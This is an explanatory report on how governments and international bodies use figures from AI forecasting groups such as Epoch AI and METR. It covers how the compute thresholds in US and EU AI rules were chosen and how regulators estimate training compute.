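# How governments and international bodies use the work of AI forecasting organizations

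## Which groups produce AI trend data and forecasts, and what do governments take from them?

AI forecasting groups are research organizations, outside both government and the AI companies, that publish trend data, estimates and forecasts about AI progress. Four small US-based nonprofits produce much of what the public knows on the subject: Epoch AI, METR, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. Their figures now appear in laws, safety assessments, energy plans and legislative hearings. Officials use them because most information about AI sits with a few people inside the companies, as Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025), and policymakers get a limited and delayed view of it.

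### The four groups

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and became an organization in April 2022. It keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centers, writes and runs benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and combines benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of model ability. It also sells research. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) lists paid consultations with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, and with the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Sevilla says that Epoch makes no official policy recommendations. It might estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover, but leave others to judge the rule.

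METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, mainly tests AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, to learn whether their developers might lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, began the work inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2022 according to Business Standard or 2023 according to The Indian Express. The team announced its separation and took its present name in 2023. METR is included among the forecasting groups because of its chart tracking the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which investors and AI companies watch closely. METR partners with UK AISI and has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks.

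The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects people's predictions and studies how to make them better. *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* (Tegan, 2022) introduced it in December 2022. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. FRI's main AI product is a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030. The institute's readers include government economists. The acknowledgements in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) include a seminar audience at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US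 Congress.

The AI Futures Project is the youngest of these groups. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and Kris Yotam's wiki dates the founding to October of that year. It writes scenarios, detailed stories of how AI development might go, and maintains an interactive model of AI progress. The first scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), described the arrival of human-level and then more capable AI within a few years. The second, *AI 2040*, is explicitly a proposal to American policymakers. It calls for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

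These groups also use each other's numbers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch AI that his team used the recent rate of software progress from Epoch's index as a parameter in its own model. FRI has asked its panel to predict METR's next measurements. METR paid for Epoch's work on a benchmark of long software tasks. When two of the groups agree, officials may therefore have less independent confirmation than it seems.

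### FLOP, training compute and doubling time

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

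FLOP counts the total operations performed. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse because the abbreviations look alike. Multiplying speed by running time gives the total. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the maximum is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If these ran at a third of their rated speed, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

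Doubling time is the other quantity that officials meet constantly. If something doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), and over one year by

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/d).

A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)), and a doubling time of 4 months means growth of 8 times a year (2^(12/4)). The same formula can be used to check published claims. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. Those two figures are consistent, since 2^(12/9) is about 2.5.

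Small errors in *d* compound into large differences over time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time of its task-length trend since 2019 as 196 days and rounds this to 7 months, although it is closer to six and a half. A doubling time of 7 months implies growth of 3.3 times a year and about 380 times over five years, while 196 days implies 3.6 times a year and about 640 times over five years.

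The choice of period affects METR's doubling time more than rounding does. The doubling time is 131 days when the trend is fitted only to models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. It is 89 days for models released since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. Both figures come from the same page, and a speechwriter could accurately quote either as "METR's doubling time".

### Four kinds of figure

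Forecasting groups publish at least four kinds of figure, and these go wrong in different ways.

**A measured series** records the results of repeated tests or counts. The main example is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human needs. This is the firmest of the four because someone ran the tests, but the values still change. When METR changed its task collection and testing software in January 2026, its figure for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that had not changed, rose from 138 minutes to 214, with an uncertainty range of 117 to 480. Two months later, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, a fix to the statistical model lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimated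 times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

**An estimate of something a company keeps secret** is different because a true value exists and somebody already knows it. Epoch's database of training compute contains many such estimates. The arithmetic is the same as in the 10,000-chip example above, but an outsider may have to guess the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of rated speed, and an error in any of these carries through to the result. Epoch makes similar inferences about data centers from satellite images and building permits. Such estimates can be badly wrong for years without anyone outside the company being able to show it.

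**An extrapolation** extends a measured trend beyond the period in which it was measured. For *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI worked out what it would take to continue existing trends in computing power, electricity and training data until 2030. It then looked for bottlenecks, judged each one likely to be surmountable, and projected how the added inputs would affect AI performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. These projections depend on the trends continuing, which even excellent past data can't guarantee. Anyone who takes a doubling time of d months from a measured series and applies 2^(12/d) to next year is also extrapolating, whether or not the group that measured the series would do the same.

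**An elicited forecast** summarizes the probabilities or dates that selected people gave when asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. The forecast was for the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The definition of AGI is also strict, requiring a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption gives an overall chance of roughly 40%. This estimate is crude because the two medians may belong to different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" still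 overstates the result.

After the Forecasting Research Institute published its first LEAP results in 2025, a critic pointed out that the survey had asked panelists to predict what the panel would later judge, but the report presented their answers as the probability of the events themselves. The institute revised both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to comments under the post.

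Forecasts of this kind also go out of date quickly. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR's best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on May 8, three days before it closed, METR published a new best of 3.1 hours.

Some products combine measured trends with judgment. The AI Futures Project's model extends a rate measured by Epoch and adds the project's own judgments about what happens when AI begins to speed up AI research. The model produces a date, and someone reading that date in a government paper can't tell from the date alone whether it came from a measured trend, a survey or a scenario.

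Readers of an official document therefore need to know whether a figure extends a measured trend or reports a panel's forecast. If the sentence "AI systems will handle day-long tasks by 2030" extends METR's trend, it helps to know which years the trend covers and whether METR has revised it since. If it reports the forecast of FRI's panel, it helps to know who answered and exactly what they were asked. The evidence that should change an official's mind also differs, because a single new test result can overturn a measurement, while a panel's median moves only when the panelists change their minds.

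### Where the figures land

Official documents differ in how far they bind anyone. From the most legal force to the least, the main kinds are:

1. **Statute.** A law can place duties on a developer because its model exceeds a number. Changing the number takes a new law, or a power that the law gives to an official body.
2. **Guidance.** A regulator explains how it will read and apply the law, for example how a company should count its training compute. Guidance usually does not bind the courts, but companies have good reason to follow it.
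3. **Official scientific assessment.** Governments commission experts to summarize the evidence, as with the *International AI Safety Report*. It obliges nobody to act.
4. **Strategy.** A government sets out its plans for AI, computing capacity or electricity. Money and later laws may follow, or may not.
5. **Testimony.** A witness tells a legislature what he or she believes. The figure enters the public record without the legislature having endorsed it.

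A document's legal force is a poor guide to its influence. A number cited in a hearing can reach more legislators than one in an annex to a regulation, and a scientific assessment may supply evidence for a statute passed years later.

Some documents look official but do not necessarily state an institution's views. Karger and colleagues published their economic forecasts as a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Ezra Karger works, but the cover states that the views do not necessarily reflect those of the bank or the Federal Reserve System. The paper's forecast of 2.5% annual growth in US output by 2030 comes from survey respondents, so it would be false to say that the Fed expects 2.5%. The economists' 3.5% forecast can also be misquoted without its condition, since it applies only if AI progress turns out to be rapid.

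### Three tests of influence

What would it mean to say that one of these groups influenced a government? Three tests help to keep the possible answers apart.

The easiest use to establish is citation, because anyone can look up an official document that quotes a figure and names its source. Epoch AI lists a Federal Reserve staff note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*, both from 2025, among the publications that mention its work. The list comes from a report that also asks for donations, so it is naturally selective, but readers can check each entry. A citation shows that someone at the agency found the figure useful, though they may have found it after making up their mind.

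**Someone from the group took part.** A researcher advised the agency, briefed its staff or helped write the document. This usually appears in contracts, acknowledgements or event programs. In 2025 Epoch's staff briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, spoke to congressional aides and to the UK's AI directorate, and attended the first meeting of Britain's AI Energy Council. METR's contract with the European AI Office also counts. Taking part gives a group the chance to persuade officials, but it doesn't show whether they listened or whether they also heard from others who gave different advice.

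Most people take influence to mean that a decision would have been different without the data or forecast, and there is rarely good evidence for that. Such evidence might be an early draft with a different number in it, minutes of the meeting at which officials changed course, or a credible account from the person who decided. Epoch has every incentive to include such a case in its impact report, but the report contains none. The closest it comes is a comment by Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, that his report on German computing strategy relied heavily on Epoch's data and "informed conversations with senior policymakers". Similarly, Vance's reading of *AI 2027* shows the scenario's reach, but Axios names no decision that followed from it.

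A group can influence a government decision without being cited, for example when an official changes a plan after a private briefing. In Epoch AI's account of itself, Sevilla wrote that it has worked repeatedly with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to inform policy decisions. Sevilla also wrote that Epoch's work for governments on sensitive topics sometimes stays unpublished and that it cannot disclose the details of upcoming regulation.

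## How were the compute thresholds in US and EU law chosen, and did forecasting groups' data shape them?

If Epoch AI's data has shaped the text of any law, it most likely did so through compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a rule places duties on a model's developer. Epoch's database would have been useful to anyone choosing a threshold in 2023, but it is hard to establish whether anyone used it, because officials named no source of data in the short explanations they gave at the time.

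### The US executive order and 10^26

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results for any AI model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national security.

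The figures in the White House text were interim. The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and the figures applied until that happened. The section gives no reason for them. It also sets a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The drafters may have based the figures on this calculation, or they may just have preferred round numbers.

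*Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports a second-hand explanation of the threshold from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre, who attended a briefing on the order, recalled an administration official saying that the threshold was meant to exclude current models and probably cover the next generation.

To aim that way, officials needed some idea of how much compute the best existing model had used, and for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, outsiders had only estimates. Henshall cited Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, and its finding that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so on that trend the leading models would reach 10^26 about 14 months after GPT-4, which fits the official's reason very well. But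 Henshall, not the official, connected Epoch's figures to that reason, and the official may have had other figures. Most of the companies in question were already working with the government on safety and could have shared their compute figures privately.

*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, called 10^26 an "arbitrary threshold". That's a little unfair if Scharre is right that the administration was aiming just above GPT-4. The 10^23 threshold for biological models is harder to defend on the same grounds. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) that by April 2024 one biological model already appeared to exceed 10^23, while no publicly known model of any kind had reached 10^26.

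Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House formally notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

### The EU AI Act and 10^25

The EU chose its compute threshold during a fight over whether to regulate large general-purpose models at all. Lawmakers had built the AI Act around systems used in particular contexts. After ChatGPT and other large general-purpose models appeared, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for these models, with training compute as the dividing line, according to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

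By late October 2023, negotiators from the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission seemed to agree on tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Spain, then chairing the member states' side, presented a draft on November 5. Later that month Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, backed self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission responded with a compromise that weakened the rules but kept the tiers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

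The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP surfaced only at the end of the negotiations. On December 7, during the final talks, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the compromise text automatically classed models above that threshold as "systemic". The negotiators reached a political agreement the next day. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces the agreement to proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency, so the threshold probably came from one of them.

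At a press briefing a few days later, the Commission said it had picked 10^25 to capture the frontier models of the day, according to the news report *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It described the figure as an initial threshold that it could change. It also said that the negotiators had not discussed specific models. But choosing a threshold to capture the frontier requires comparing it with current models, so officials or their advisers presumably made that comparison before the talks, though there is no public account of it.

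Article 51 of the final text presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The count is cumulative, so it includes compute used for work such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating synthetic data. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, such as how many people use them. In recital 111, which explains the rule, lawmakers described training compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities, but they did not explain why they chose 10^25.

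### Why the numbers differ by a factor of ten

The EU wanted its threshold to cover the most capable models already on the market, while the Biden administration wanted to exempt those and get reports on the next ones. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that proposals for thresholds had split the same way. Some would have set the threshold at the level of current models, and others above any model yet deployed, at 10^26 or even 10^27.

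At the time, the US threshold therefore covered no models and the EU threshold covered very few. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote the day after the EU deal that 10^25 was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. He cited a study by The Future Society, a nonprofit, for this list, which suggests that Epoch's database was not the only source of such figures in Brussels.

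Less than four months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted the opposite problem, that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. An H100, then the latest Nvidia chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so at 40% efficiency 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours. Clark assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour and multiplied the total by 1.5 to allow for failed runs and other mishaps, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. Few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million, including, he guessed, the French company Mistral.

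Clark had a stake, since his company builds such models, but his arithmetic is easy to check, and events have mostly supported him. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

The US threshold is ten times the EU's, so if the leading developers' training compute doubles every six months, they cross it about 20 months later. The EU's duties are heavier. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft, while the US order mostly required developers to share information. It would have been at least as natural to pair the lighter duty with the lower threshold, since reporting places little burden on a company.

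### Later American rules

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again, this time for export control. A Commerce Department rule required a license to export a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) if its training had used more than 10^26 operations and its developer had not published the weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

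A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, also used 10^26, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. It also adds a revenue test, so its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost test instead. Apart from models distilled from larger ones, the act covered a model only if it had used more than 10^26 operations and its compute had cost over $100 million. The state later amended the act to follow California's approach, with the $500 million revenue test.

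By Clark's estimate, a run of 10^26 operations cost almost exactly $100 million in 2024, so New York's compute and cost conditions would at first have covered nearly the same models. As computing got cheaper, a 10^26 run would have cost less than $100 million, and the effective compute threshold would have risen without legislators voting to change it. A revenue test does not shift with the price of computing, but it spares a small company the heaviest duties no matter how much compute its model used.

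| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (agreed December 2023) | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Commission may designate other models | In force |
| US export rule on model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 operations, unpublished weights only | None | Rescission announced May 2025 |
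| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The American rules written after 2023 appear to have taken their compute threshold from the executive order. The reason the official gave in 2023 still partly justifies it, because a threshold meant to cover the next generation of models should cover them when they arrive. But as training compute grows, the same threshold gradually goes from covering one or two future models to covering most new models from the largest companies.

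### Where Epoch's data does appear

The clearest case is the European Commission's question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Commission explains there that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It cites a 2024 study by Epoch AI for its statement that training a model at that level "is currently estimated to cost tens of millions of Euros".

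The study can't be the basis for the EU's threshold, because negotiators had settled on 10^25 in December 2023, before it appeared. The Commission's citation supports only the cost, and the Commission cites no source for setting the line at 10^25. A worried startup can infer from the Epoch figure that the rule probably doesn't apply to it. The Commission had included the sentence by December 2024 and kept it when it revised the text in 2025.

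The Commission's "tens of millions" is somewhat above Clark's $10.4 million. Part of the gap may come from the chips. For the older A100, which many developers still used, Clark's assumptions give about $12 million per 10^25 operations, or about $18 million with an allowance for mishaps. The Commission does not explain which costs its figure includes. Its estimate of what the threshold "currently" costs will also go out of date, since the threshold is fixed and the price of computing falls.

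Individual researchers may also have brought forecasting groups' data to officials. Heim wrote in April 2024 that his views drew on a year of discussions with governments, among others, and that year covers the drafting of both thresholds. He refers readers to Epoch's database for the data in his chart comparing the two thresholds with existing models. So at least one person who was talking to officials at the time knew Epoch's figures well. What he told them, and whether it affected either threshold, isn't public.

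There is better evidence that forecasting groups have been involved in work on updating the EU threshold. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) on measuring training compute and updating the threshold, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Its six authors include Heim and Epoch's Jaime Sevilla. They propose regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The Commission had said that it would draw on the centre's work when clarifying how it classifies models. An Epoch researcher therefore helped write official advice on how to change the threshold, which counts as participation under the second test above, though there is no sign yet that the number has changed.

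We can say only that Epoch's estimates agree with the reasons officials gave for the original thresholds, which is weak evidence that the estimates shaped them. Anyone who knew roughly how much compute was used to train GPT-4, from any source, would have put a threshold for current models near 10^25 and one for future models near 10^26, because people tend to choose powers of ten as thresholds.

### Is compute a good legal trigger?

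Heim gives six reasons to base thresholds on training compute, and they build on each other. The first is that more training compute generally produces a more capable model. Researchers have measured this relationship in scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Small versions trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about that level. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. If the jumps are real, they strengthen the case for examining every model of unprecedented size, since nobody can be sure what it will be able to do.

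The other reasons are practical. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design or its use of chips, even before training begins. Companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the model. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold usually makes the model weaker, and therefore less dangerous. Since ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. No other measure has all of these properties. For example, a benchmark score can't be measured until the model exists.

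Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Data quality, architecture and later optimization all affect what a model can do, and the harm also depends on how people deploy it. Supporters of thresholds mostly concede this. Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for capability, and Heim answers that crossing a threshold should only trigger a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the strongest language models have consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. However, I find no good reply to Cohere's objection in the case of narrow scientific models.

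The same law journal article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours when researchers used it to look for toxic molecules. In some fields, building a dangerous tool may take too little compute for any threshold to be practical. The executive order's separate biological threshold would have only partly helped.

Better algorithms are a more serious difficulty. By one estimate in that article, algorithmic improvements help language models as much every nine months as doubling the training budget would. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about 30 months. Heim doubts that this means the threshold should be lowered. In his view, it should rise as the most advanced models grow if the purpose is to examine those models, and fall if the purpose is to catch a fixed level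 of danger. The EU's text leaves the direction open. Under Article 51, the Commission must take account of both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Heim considers the second misplaced, because a more efficient chip makes 10^25 operations cheaper but doesn't make the resulting model better.

Companies might also try to stay under the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that a threshold gives them a reason to get the same performance with less compute. Heim replied that less compute means a weaker model. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers can get similar ability from a smaller training run by using more compute for inference, the computing a model does when it answers.

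Thresholds can also become outdated if nobody updates them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), commenting on a draft report about frontier AI for California, called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. LawAI expects fixed thresholds to fail by default, either by covering models that have turned out to be harmless or by missing smaller ones that have become dangerous. To keep its definitions current, California will have its Department of Technology recommend changes every year from 2027. In the EU, experts and member governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported.

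Lawyers have also questioned the choice of a single number. CERRE regards it as a significant departure from the technological neutrality of the original AI Act. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, accepts that developers need a clear line and that a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty, but doubts that FLOP is the right thing to count. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, defended the FLOP number in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* as "sort of the best thing we have".

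The US government has since tried a capability test instead of a compute threshold. An executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order's text, which CNAS (2026) published with comments by its experts, also leaves the threshold to the agencies. A capability test measures the danger more directly than compute does, and a secret one is harder to game. But a developer cannot know the result before it has trained the model, and outsiders cannot estimate which models qualify, as they can with the 10^26 compute threshold.

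## How do regulators learn which models cross a compute threshold?

Regulators mostly rely on developers to tell them. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company's figure is itself an estimate, because nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. If a company doesn't report a figure, officials have to estimate the compute from the outside, as Epoch AI does for its database.

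### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method starts from the chips. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they achieved on average. This is the same calculation as in the 10,000-chip example above. U is the hardest of the four to know from outside. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%, according to Heim and his co-authors, who wrote the Joint Research Centre's 2025 study of compute thresholds. An outsider who knew everything except U could therefore be wrong by up to a factor of three.

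The parameter method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trained on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should include only those.

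Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and trained on about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's own paper on the model also gives 3.8 × 10^25, but Meta probably did a similar calculation, so the match is only limited confirmation. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. Heim and his co-authors included it and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

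The hardware method is a more independent check. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, they would have needed 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Leading training runs usually last two to four months, so the two methods are at least compatible here. Across 23 models in Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

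### When the developer discloses nothing

Many developers publish neither their token counts nor their chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of their language models from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

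Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25, and it labeled nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. It gave no number for eight of the speculative ones. For example, it included OpenAI's video generator Sora because users preferred it to a Meta model that had used slightly under 10^25, and because OpenAI had more chips. None of the high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so outside estimates are least reliable for the companies that regulators probably care about most.

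Errors of this size matter much more near the threshold than for a model at 4 × 10^26. Six of the 33 models are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. One of them is Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch raised the estimate to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used 10^25.

### What the Commission asks of developers

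The Commission published its guidelines on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines introduced a second, much lower compute figure. The AI Act places some duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on developers of general-purpose models of every size. But it defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform, which is hard for a developer to check. The Commission therefore generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

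The Commission published a calculation for the 10^23 threshold but never for the 10^25 one. A recital in the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters count as general. To convert parameters into compute, the Commission applied the two formulas to eight unnamed models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote, saying that several of its earlier examples came from academic groups and research nonprofits and that it decided these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The technology news site The Stack, in its report on the guidelines, used Epoch's figures for the number of models affected, which were at least 201,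 with another 126 possible.

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission expects a developer to estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must keep track of the total throughout the model's life, including later training. In the notification, the developer must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. Developers may use either formula or another method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. That margin is much narrower than Epoch's for undisclosed models, but a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could still be on either side of the threshold.

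A developer can also argue that its model, though above the threshold, isn't among the most advanced. It should then submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them "based on scaling analyses" if the model doesn't exist yet. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission also treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, a third of the relevant threshold applies instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

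### The Joint Research Centre's studies

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on classifying models. Their six studies came out together in October 2025. One covers training compute, and the others cover the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches.

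The compute study has two editors and four authors: Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Epoch's Jaime Sevilla. Erben has also written for Epoch, and Sevilla had already co-written an internal report on general-purpose models for the centre in 2024. The centre published the studies as their authors' opinions, and the compute study states that not every author agrees with every claim.

The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that it took the pool's input into account, but which parts it used is less clear. Epoch uses both of the formulas in the guidelines, but so does the whole field, and the Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for the parameter method. The clearest agreement is on timing. Heim and his co-authors argued that a company knows enough to notify once it has committed its chips to the main run. Their study gives inconsistent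 figures for when that happens, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training begins.

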